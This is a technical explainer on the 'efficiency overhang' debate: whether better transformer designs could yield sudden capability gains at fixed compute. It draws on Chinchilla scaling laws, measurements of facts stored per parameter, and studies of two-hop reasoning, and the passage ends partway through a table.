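# Can more efficient AI designs produce sudden capability gains? The evidence for and against an efficiency overhang

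## The overhang argument and the quantities it is stated in

An efficiency overhang is the supposed extra capability that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could reach with existing computers and data, but that present designs do not achieve. Some researchers and forecasters think that such an overhang exists and that one or a few good ideas could release it within months, sharply improving AI systems without larger data centres or more training text. Others expect efficiency to keep improving in smaller steps. The dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, and especially the transformer, the design that nearly all of them share.

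### Transformers, compute and loss

A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists once through a stack of layers, in a fixed order. Within a layer, one step mixes in information from earlier tokens and another transforms each token's list separately. Both steps multiply the lists by parameters, also called weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A model usually has billions of them. In the standard "dense" form, the model uses every parameter to process every token, whether the token is a comma or part of a rare enzyme's name. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more likely.

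The number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in the training text, D, determine the training compute C, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Running the model on one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Computing how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N, which gives the usual approximation C ≈ 6ND.

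The standard measure of the result is the pretraining loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token in text it had not seen. A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.94 means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone guessing among seven equally likely tokens.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss from N, D or C. The best known is the "Chinchilla" law of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This team at the company DeepMind trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

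L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is a floor, the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. If there is an overhang, it lies in the two penalties, because no redesign can lower E.

Chinchilla, which the team built to test the law, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the parameter penalty is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. By the same steps, the data penalty is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.99. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute as Gopher but more than four times as much text. Although their predicted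 losses differ by only 0.06, Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of exam-style questions. Developers had been following an earlier scaling law from OpenAI and putting most of their extra compute into size, and a better division of the same budget brought a visible gain almost at once.

The shape of the law has held up better than its constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted them. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the printed constants even less accurate. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, these give a loss of 1.97, with the penalties for limited parameters and limited data nearly equal at 0.08 each, whereas the original constants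 make the data penalty twice the parameter penalty. The new constants also imply that the best use of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla's ratio, while the old ones imply about 70.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), a second check on the same graph, put the uncertainty of the key exponent at more than forty times the published figure, but did not overturn the main rule that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion. The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to a different collection of web pages, with the two exponents held equal, and put both at about 0.353. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law describes the data it was fitted to well but predicts worse the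 further it is extrapolated beyond them in compute, and today's largest training runs lie far beyond them.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Losses and test scores are awkward units for comparing one improvement with another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, translate improvements into a common currency, the compute-equivalent gain. The recipe has four steps:

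1. Train a model as well as possible with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Do the same with the improvement added, again with compute C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved design would need to match the improved score.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

If the old design would need five times the training compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test may be less useful than five times the training compute, because extra training tends to help on everything, while many improvements help in only one area.

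The estimated efficiency gain can also depend on small details of a scaling-law fit. Suppose a developer in 2022 had stayed with 300 billion training tokens and tried to match Chinchilla's loss only by making the model larger. Under the corrected constants, this would have taken about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. Under the constants first published, no model of any size would have matched it, because the penalty for limited data alone keeps the loss above Chinchilla's. The estimated gain from switching to Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore either about sevenfold or infinite, depending on the fit.

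A further complication is that the gain may change with the size of the budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function of compute instead of a single number. Two invented redesigns show what is at stake. Let the old design's excess loss, the part above the floor E, be 1/√C, with C in arbitrary units. Redesign P makes every operation do the work of four, so its excess loss is 1/√(4C). Redesign Q changes the exponent from 0.5 to 0.75 but has a worse starting point, and its excess loss is 5/C^0.75. (Real exponents are much smaller; these keep the arithmetic easy.)

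| Training compute | Old design: excess loss | P: excess loss | P: gain | Q: excess loss | Q: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.158 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4 | 0.005 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.00016 | 40 |

A researcher who tests only at 10,000 units measures the same gain for P and Q. At 100 units Q looks like a mistake, but at a million its gain is ten times that of P, and the gap keeps widening beyond that.

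A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes the same contrast with a graph of capability against compute: a constant gain shifts the line sideways, and a scale-dependent gain makes it steeper. This matters for overhangs because a constant gain can surprise people only by being large, whereas a scale-dependent gain can be understated or missed in the small trials where researchers test most ideas. A company with a big budget then gets the full gain on its first full-sized run. But such a gain helps little without the compute, and if budgets grow gradually, so does the gain. Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the past progress they could account for to two scale-dependent changes, one of them the move to transformers from an older design, the LSTM.

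More changes of this sort may be possible. Theory for simplified cases suggests an exponent of one half for both penalties in the Chinchilla law. The measured exponents are 0.34 and 0.28, and Hoffmann and colleagues urged future designers to raise them.

A step-change means several years of ordinary progress within months, so the size of gain that counts as one depends on the ordinary rate. If efficiency tripled every year, three years of progress would be a factor of 27. P's factor of 4 would then be a little over a year of progress, while Q's factor of 40 at the largest budget would put its owner more than three years ahead.

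### Three things that people call an overhang

The word "overhang" first described hardware, though the idea is a little older. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that computers were so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt". The phrase "hardware overhang" appears in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post of 7 October 2010 by the researcher Anders Sandberg about a talk given with Carl Shulman. Their conference paper was Shulman and Sandberg (2010), *Implications of a software-limited singularity*.

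According to the post, if hardware limits AI progress, the first human-level system will run on the biggest machine anyone can afford, with no capacity left to run extra copies. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving while researchers are stuck. When they find the missing insight, computers will be far more powerful than the system needs, so it can immediately run in many copies or much faster. Human-level AI would therefore arrive gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late. By May 2011 the phrase had appeared in the technology blog post *future technology merger or trainwreck*, and AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gave what became a standard definition: enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software.

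People then began using the term in different ways. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo “compute overhang”*, complained that it had no agreed meaning and that friends had defined it differently when asked, and argued that writers should define the term or drop it. At least three meanings are worth distinguishing, because each puts the unused potential in a different place.

In the older sense of "overhang", the potential is in unused hardware, and software releases it. According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, this sense has faded somewhat, but it still matters that a single training run could take the world from nobody having some capability to anyone with the weights running large numbers of copies.

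An overhang can also consist of untapped potential in algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, describes a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. A reader commenting under Stein-Perlman's post suggests more specifically that the world might be "one/a few easy-to-find insight(s) away" from human-level AI at a much smaller budget than today's largest training runs. The wiki's example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 from hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. The algorithmic gain averages roughly a doubling each year over those fifteen years, so the example is better evidence that untapped potential can exist than that it is realized suddenly.

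The third meaning is abilities already latent in trained models, which a technique that needs little compute can bring out. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques, including giving the model a web browser or calculator, writing better prompts, and using programs that pick the best of many answers. Most had compute-equivalent gains above 5 on the tests in question, and some above 20, while any extra training typically took under 1% of the compute used in the original run. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, known as chain of thought, had a gain above 9 on many tests. It needed no training, but each answer took about ten times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's papers and put little weight on any single one. Many more people can bring out these latent abilities, since nobody has to repeat the large training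 run.

The claim that transformers are wasteful belongs to the second group. It is about algorithms that nobody has yet discovered or made to work at full scale.

### The efficiency argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Present models waste much of their parameters, operations or training data.
2. Ideas within reach can remove the waste.
3. Developers can turn what they save into capability, and not only into lower cost.
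4. The gains arrive together and not bit by bit.

If all four premises hold, capability jumps while compute and data stay the same. The premises are fairly independent, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Researchers can look for waste inside trained models by measuring how many bits of fact a parameter holds, checking whether the same fact is stored in several places in the weights, and testing how much of a network they can delete before its performance suffers. They can look for wasted data by comparing models with people, who learn a language from far fewer words. But something that looks wasted may still be useful. Spare parameters may make training quick by giving the model many places to store a new fact, in which case a leaner model would use less memory but take longer to train. Cutting down a finished model is therefore weaker evidence of waste than training a lean one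 from the start and finding that it performs as well.

Even if the waste is real, no one may be able to remove it. The direct test is to build a leaner design and compare it with an equally well-tuned transformer on equal compute, preferably at several budgets, since results at a single budget cannot separate P from Q. The search so far provides indirect evidence. The Epoch AI post suggests that ideas which greatly raise capability at fixed compute are probably hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found them, but allows that automated AI researchers might succeed where people have not. More effort may not bring proportionally more progress. Sandberg guesses that 10,000 people working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 people working for ten, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last.

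The Chinchilla formula shows what turning savings into capability involves. If a redesign let each parameter do the work of ten with the same number of operations, Chinchilla's parameter penalty would fall from 0.081 to 0.037 and its loss from 1.974 to 1.929, using the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. The old design could reach that loss with between six and seven times the compute. To get the full factor of ten, the developer would have to rebalance, using about a third as many parameters and three times as much text. If the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty remains however good the parameters become, which limits the gain to the equivalent of roughly 60 times the compute. This limit depends on the formula's accuracy, but it means that evidence of wasted storage cannot settle the question without evidence about data.

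Commercial choices also matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers deliberately train many models far past that ratio to get small models that are cheap to run. How companies used earlier savings is therefore relevant evidence. If they use most of a new saving to lower prices, the result is much more AI of about the same ability.

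Whether capability gains come suddenly depends partly on the size and timing of efficiency improvements. Gundlach and colleagues ask whether algorithmic progress follows a smooth trend, like the steady improvement of computer chips, or comes in bursts with long quiet stretches between them. A sudden jump would be more plausible if two or three large improvements dominated past progress than if it came from many small ones. It also matters whether separate savings add up when one model uses them all, or overlap because they remove the same waste. Release schedules make the record harder to interpret, because a company that puts a year of small improvements into one new model appears to have made a sudden jump even though its progress was gradual.

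## How many facts a transformer can hold

Unused storage is the easiest to measure of the kinds of waste assumed in the efficiency argument. Several teams have measured it by filling small transformers with invented facts until no more would fit.

### Counting knowledge in bits

Ordinary text does not suit the test, because nobody can tell how much of a right answer a model has stored and how much it has inferred. Random facts leave nothing to infer, and their information content follows from simple arithmetic. An answer picked at random from 1,024 possibilities carries log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. If a trained model gives the right answer a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model holds 9 of the 10. Over a whole dataset:

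stored information = entropy of the dataset − remaining loss on it

The experimenters repeat this with larger and larger datasets until the amount of information the model stores stops rising. They divide that maximum by the number of parameters to get the model's capacity in bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used the simplest version of the method. They trained transformers of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and each sequence carried 704 bits. The models memorised small datasets completely. On large ones, the amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold roughly 5,000 sequences. Training may not find the best weights, so the figure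 is a lower bound on what the architecture can hold.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, stayed closer to ordinary knowledge. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and wrote these up in English from sentence templates. Most words in such a biography are filler, so they counted only the loss on the words that carry facts:

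bits learned = N·log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + N·log₂(S₀/e^p₂)

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible sets of attributes (about 2^47.6), and p₁ and p₂ the remaining losses on names and attributes. If a model has learned nothing about the attributes, e^p₂ = S₀ and the second term is zero. With perfect recall, p₂ is zero and the term is 47.6 bits per person. Including names, perfect recall of a million people takes about 55 million bits.

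When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording, the models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter. Their depth and width made little difference. At that rate, storing the facts about the million people would take a model of about 27 million parameters.

### Exposure, precision and junk

With only 100 exposures, peak capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Both results can apply within a single model trained on real text, because the text repeats some facts far more often than others. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that one pass through a large web crawl might present the capital of the United States a million times, while a minor official's birthday may appear a handful of times. Rare facts therefore take up more parameters per bit than common ones.

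Architecture made little difference to capacity once training was long enough. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, every architecture tested stored close to 2 bits per parameter, even with the feed-forward layers removed, which transform each token's list of numbers separately. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs, and further tests traced the gap to their "gated" feed-forward layers. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token. The one tested used 8.8% of them at a time, yet its capacity fell by at most a factor of 1.3. A model can therefore store facts in far more parameters than it uses to process each token.

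Junk text reduced capacity much more. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if the model saw each fact 100 times. The loss shrank to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special token before the useful passages, as a web address might mark a Wikipedia page, cut the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2 without changing the architecture.

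Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded their models' parameters after training at 16-bit precision. Rounding to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At least half the bits in each 16-bit parameter were therefore not needed to store facts. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that moving from 16-bit to 32-bit training doubled the memory used but raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

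### Why one team found 2 bits and another 3.6

Part of the difference is probably training time. Morris and colleagues trained every model for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so they repeated a dataset of 16,000 sequences about 128,000 times, but their two largest datasets, of 4 and 8 million sequences, only about 500 and 250 times. On those two datasets, memorization in the model they examined most closely was still well below its plateau when training stopped, and they expected it to keep rising.

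The tasks also differ in how much of what the model learns is counted. In a random sequence, the model has to memorise every token, and all of them count. A model trained on biographies must also learn the sentence templates, piece names together from several tokens, and retrieve a birthday whatever the wording around the name. This takes parameters but doesn't add to the number of bits counted. Allen-Zhu and Li derived the lower figure from losses and used rounding parameters as a further test, although Morris and colleagues describe it as an estimate made by rounding.

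The number of bits a transformer can store per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and finds about 0.78 bits per parameter. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), a small two-layer transformer that had to learn a random number for each pair of numbers stored 2.9 bits per parameter. All these figures lie within a factor of five of each other.

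### A claim that earlier work underestimated capacity

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that earlier experimenters trained too briefly and tuned too little, and that language models may hold substantially more information than those results suggest. Their facts are triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with the object chosen at random. They built 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, each with three relations and a third as many entities as facts. For each dataset, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token.

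They put far more effort into this search than earlier teams had. They used every fact in every training step, because random batches had caused setbacks that made the models look less capable, and they repeated each fact up to 40,000 times. A run counted as a success only if the model answered every question correctly for 50 steps in a row. For each dataset, they tried 60 combinations of training settings under each of two learning-rate schedules, with three random starting points.

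The required width grew very slowly, from 3.3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. The best fit was d = 2.756·ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09, where d is the width and N the number of facts. A statistical test rejected a straight line and a power law but not this formula. The evidence against the power law depends on the largest datasets, since the test does not reject it on data up to 6,240 facts.

Tuning made a large difference. When the team adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, the width grew roughly as N^0.75. The number of parameters outside the embedding table grows with the square of the width, so it rose as about N^1.5, worse than the proportional growth earlier studies had found.

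The logarithmic saving is in the width, which doesn't account for most of the model's size. A transformer also has an embedding table, with one row of d numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own token, so the table grew with the dataset. Describing N random facts about n entities takes about N·log₂(n) bits, since each answer is one of n possibilities. For the largest dataset this is 49,920 × 14.02, or about 700,000 bits.

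| Facts | Width needed (average of three runs) | Bits in the dataset | Parameters outside the table | Parameters in the table | Bits per parameter, counting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 176 | 180 | 60 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 6,257 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 68,780 | 2,680 | 29,900 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 700,000 | 4,617 | 316,217 | 2.18 |

To hold everything, the 4,617 parameters outside the table would each have to store about 152 bits, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. Even if they used all 32 bits, they could hold only a fifth of the information. The rest must be in the table, which makes up 99% of the largest model. Basareh and colleagues do this count themselves and report 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, with signs that the figure is levelling off.

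Measured in bits, their result does not show that earlier work underestimated capacity. They used 40 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li, and much more tuning, but still got nearly the same figure, about 2 bits per parameter. That is well below the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues found, which suggests that training time does not fully explain the difference between the two earlier estimates.

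Another of their experiments supports this. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and shrank the vocabulary 48-fold, from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The required width rose from 6 to 45. Counting all parameters, the first model stores about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8, although three quarters of the second model's parameters lie outside the table. So the information can move out of the table, but the number of parameters needed per bit hardly changes. Developers of ordinary language models fix the vocabulary before training and split most names into several tokens, so the table cannot grow with every new fact, and there is no reason to expect the logarithmic rule to apply to these models.

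The results still show that poor tuning can make a transformer look much less capable than it is, and can even change the apparent scaling law. Tuning also affected whether models could exploit regularities in the facts. When every relation was symmetric, so that half the facts followed from the other half, narrower models were enough, but only when tuned with the full search.

A newer architecture may also store more facts per parameter. The team repeated the test with OLMo-3, an open model design, which learned 6,240 facts at a width of 6. The GPT-2 design needed a width of about 14 to learn as many. OLMo-3's result is about 5.3 bits per parameter if the model uses one table for both reading and writing tokens, as the GPT-2 version does, and about 2.7 if it uses two. So 2 bits per parameter is unlikely to be a ceiling for all transformers.

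Adding depth helped less. At a width of 8, a model with one layer learned 730 facts and a model with sixteen layers learned 4,850, less than seven times as many. The deeper models used up more of their training allowance, so longer training might increase the gain from depth.

### Limits from theory

Random facts cannot be compressed, so a memory's size in bits limits how many it can hold. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) shows that perfect recall of N random associations with M possible answers takes at least N·log M bits. It also shows how a transformer can come close to this limit. Each input and output is assigned a random list of d numbers. Multiplying each number in the output's list by each number in the input's list gives a d-by-d grid that stores the pair, and the grids for all pairs are added together. Multiplying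 the summed grid by one input's list then returns mostly the matching output, because random lists in many dimensions barely overlap. The grid's d² numbers can hold nearly d² pairs, falling short only by logarithmic factors.

Their bound also covers facts of unequal frequency. If the r-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to r^(−a), with a above 1, the loss of a model of B bits is at least a constant times B^(1−a). The exponent depends on the data, and no storage scheme can improve it. If missing facts were the main reason that small models predict badly, better storage could lower the parameter penalty in the Chinchilla law by a constant factor but could not make it fall faster with size. The gain would then resemble that of redesign P in the earlier example, which was the same at every budget.

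*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) seems to contradict this. It proves that a transformer can memorise labels for N input sequences using a number of parameters that grows only as the square root of N, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no transformer can do fundamentally better. A million facts would then need around a thousand parameters. The proof assumes that the lists of numbers representing different tokens are a minimum distance apart. Without an assumption like this, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to N.

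The proof uses fewer parameters by making each one more precise. A thousand parameters can encode a million yes-or-no labels only if each parameter is about a thousand bits long, so the total is still about a million bits. With ordinary 16-bit numbers, the same labels need at least 62,500 parameters. Nichani and colleagues add that such constructions are unwieldy and that a model cannot learn them at realistic precision. The square-root bound is correct for the number of parameters, but it is not evidence that present models have spare memory.

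### Facts stored in the geometry of the embeddings

In the grid of pairs, each entity's list is an arbitrary label. If training can adjust the lists, they can hold the facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can then answer questions about N subjects and R relations with a width of about 6R·log N. A person's list contains one block for the birthplace, another for the occupation, and so on. The feed-forward layers only pick out the block needed to answer the question.

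Trained models find a similar solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, models with adjustable embeddings learned all the facts at a width of 128, whereas models with frozen random embeddings needed 512. Ravfogel and colleagues also froze a trained model, replaced all the facts, and rewrote only the subjects' lists to match. The model answered many of the new questions without retraining, which suggests that its feed-forward layer had learned to select answers rather than memorise them. Consistent with this, about four in five mistakes by models that were too narrow gave the right subject's answer to a different question.

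Ravfogel and colleagues state that the total number of parameters remains similar. Using them takes less computation, because fetching a token's row from a table requires almost no arithmetic, while every parameter in a feed-forward layer takes part in a multiplication. Lookup tables could therefore reduce the computation needed to run a model of the same capacity, and recent designs with large lookup memories build on that idea.

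A tidy geometry also doesn't imply that a model stores its facts more compactly. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the links of a network and found that the embeddings reflected distances across the whole network, including between points that had never appeared together. A plain list needs one entry per link, while the geometric version needs several numbers per point. A branching tree has fewer links than points, so the plain list is shorter, but the geometry still appears. The geometry helps with reasoning, because finding a route that would otherwise take many lookups becomes something like a single step. The researchers also found a cleaner geometry in a simpler type of model, and take this as a sign that transformers have room to improve.

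### Fact stores built by hand

So far, none of the hand-built constructions covered here has packed facts better than gradient descent (the gradual adjustment of weights in training). If gradient descent packed facts badly, a designer who set the weights directly should be able to do better. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues report in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that earlier hand-built feed-forward layers needed over 100 times as many parameters as trained ones. Their own version compresses each answer into a short code, then expands the code into the full output. It is the first hand-built layer whose parameter count grows at the same rate as that of trained layers, about F·log F parameters for F facts, which is also the theoretical minimum rate.

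In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues simplified the recipe to a single formula. It passes the input through two random grids of weights, multiplies the results together, and outputs a sum of the stored answers, each weighted by how closely its key resembles the input. This also reaches the optimal growth rate, but in isolation it stores 6 to 10 times fewer facts than a trained layer of the same size. A variant that fits its output weights to the particular facts comes within a factor of 3 of a trained layer's capacity inside a transformer.

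A layer that holds more facts can also be harder to use. Dugan and colleagues found that spreading the answers further apart let a layer hold more facts but made it harder to train a transformer around it. Garcia and colleagues explain that a transformer's attention step passes on only an approximate version of the question, so the layer that stores the facts has to tolerate errors. Some of the apparently unused capacity in trained models may be needed for that tolerance.

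### The distance to the limit

The number of facts a well-trained transformer can store already grows at the best possible rate, with twice the parameters holding about twice the bits. Any remaining waste is in how many bits each parameter stores. Allen-Zhu and Li's models store 2 bits in each 8-bit parameter, a quarter of the raw memory. Morris and colleagues' models use about 22% at 16-bit precision. A perfect store would therefore hold four to five times as much in the same memory, but no one has shown that a network can fill its memory completely and still retrieve what it holds.

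The capacity losses that experimenters have managed to remove came mostly from training rather than architecture. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, changing the architecture changed the capacity of fully trained models by a factor of about 1.3, though the OLMo-3 result hints at a larger effect. Reducing the exposures to each fact from 1,000 to 100 halved capacity, and adding junk text to the training data cut it by a factor of as much as twenty. For rare facts in real training data, slow learning therefore accounts for more of the shortfall than architecture does. Repetition can recover the lost factor of 2, but it takes ten times as much training on those facts. It is harder to tell whether training or architecture keeps models from storing more than 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Longer training has not raised that limit, and hand-built layers do not show that better weights exist for training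 to find.

Suppose a perfect fact store made every parameter of Chinchilla four times as effective. This assumption is generous, because parameters do much besides hold facts. Using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the predicted loss would fall from 1.974 to about 1.943, and the old design would need about 3.5 times the compute to match it. If efficiency tripled every year, this gain would equal a little over one year of progress.

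## Whether transformers store the same fact more than once

The capacity tests measured how many different facts a transformer can store when each question needs only one of them. Questions that need two facts in sequence may require more capacity, because the model may have to store the second fact in two places.

### Why the order of the layers matters

Suppose Bob's mother is Alice and Alice's boss is Mary. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" in a single pass through its layers, a transformer has to find Alice and then look up her boss, Mary. If it finds Alice in layer 10, it can use the fact about Alice's boss only if a later layer stores it. But to answer "Who is Alice's boss's dentist?", it needs the same fact first, so an early layer has to store it too. A model that answers both questions this way seems to need two copies of the fact, one in an early layer and one in a later layer.

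Researchers call these two-hop questions and call the person in the middle (here Alice) the bridge. The difficulty arises only when the model answers without writing out the intermediate step. If it first writes "Bob's mother is Alice", the word "Alice" enters the bottom layer like any other token, and one stored copy of each fact is enough.

### Three schemes and what they cost

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, compared three ways a model might handle such questions. Let there be P people, each with R relationships (mother, boss and so on) to other people chosen at random. Naming one person out of P takes log₂P bits. The model could memorise the answer to every two-hop question separately, keep two copies of a table of single facts, or keep one table and use it twice. With 100,000 people and 17 relationships, log₂P is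 16.6, and the costs are:

| Scheme | Bits needed | Total | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise every answer | P·R²·log₂P | 480 million | 240 million |
| Two copies of the lookup | 2·P·R·log₂P | 56 million | 28 million |
| One reusable lookup | P·R·log₂P | 28 million | 14 million |

The people's names add about 4 million bits to each total.

The schemes also differ in which new questions a model can answer. A model that memorises answers can handle only questions it has seen. With two copies, a model can answer a new combination if the first fact has appeared as a first step in training and the second as a second step. With one reusable lookup, it can combine any two facts it knows. Johnston and colleagues could therefore test the schemes by both storage and generalisation.

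### Filling small models with two-hop questions

The researchers invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, gave each 17 relationships and 4 other properties such as an employer, and trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters. The training data had ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question and included a one-hop question for every fact. They trained the models until improvement had practically stopped, which typically took about 160 billion tokens.

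The storage test relies on the earlier finding that transformers hold about 2 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 28 million parameters might be just large enough to answer every question about 100,000 people. It would be storing 2 bits per parameter if it kept two copies of each fact, 1 bit if it kept one copy, and 17 bits if it had memorised every answer, which is more than a 16-bit parameter can hold. In the real models, the two-copy scheme fitted the 2-bit limit far better than the other two.

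By itself this would be weak evidence. The team's one-hop models reached only 1.6 bits per parameter, and a model that stored a single copy half as densely would give the same result. The generalisation test is more convincing. Models could answer a new two-hop question when only that exact combination was missing from training. But when some person, relationship or fact had never appeared in one of the two steps, they did no better than guessing, even though they had seen every fact involved in one-hop questions. We would expect this pattern if the models stored two copies of each fact, but not if they reused a single lookup for both steps.

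When the models used chain of thought, writing out the bridge before answering, they stored more than they could have with two copies of each fact and came close to the limit for a single lookup. They therefore seem to learn each fact once in this setting. Generalisation also improved, though less consistently than would be expected from a reusable lookup. The models always generalised to second-step facts that they had seen only in one-hop questions, but never to people who had not appeared in the first position. In other cases, results varied between runs.

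Johnston and colleagues also looked for the bridge directly with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal numbers. If a model finds Alice on the way to Mary, a probe should be able to detect Alice partway through. But the bridge was no easier to detect in models that generalised than in models that had memorised their answers, and it was barely easier to detect than some other relative of Bob's. The study's evidence for two copies is therefore indirect.

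Training can also leave a model storing facts less efficiently than it could. With 4 relationships instead of 17, each two-hop answer counted for more in the training loss than each single fact. Some small models used up their capacity memorising two-hop answers separately and hardly learned the single facts. A better solution would have fit in these models, but reaching it would have required losing correct answers first.

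### Storing a fact in the right place is not enough

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem as "depth-local storage", meaning that a fact learned in one layer is not available in another. They trained models on 10,000 facts about two separate groups of 500 invented entities, but included two-hop questions about only the first group. A standard transformer correctly answered fewer than 20% of new two-hop questions about the first group and almost none about the second.

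The position of the fact within the question also matters. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on similar data. It eventually learned to answer questions when it had seen the first fact only on its own, but never when it had seen the second fact only on its own. They traced the failure to the upper layers. When the model recalled a single fact, the answer was already formed by layer 5 and the layers above only converted it into output, so training had never required those layers to look up the fact. Training the upper layers further on the single facts, presented as internal numbers rather than words, made the failed questions much easier for the model.

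On this account, only second steps need an extra copy of a fact, because the copy in the lower layers serves for both simple questions and first steps. Johnston and colleagues found failures in both first and second steps, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

There is also evidence from a larger model trained on ordinary text. For *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), He, Chen and colleagues used an editing method to write altered facts directly into chosen layers of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They then asked two-hop questions that depended on the altered facts:

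| Layers edited | Correct when the altered fact is the first step | Correct when it is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

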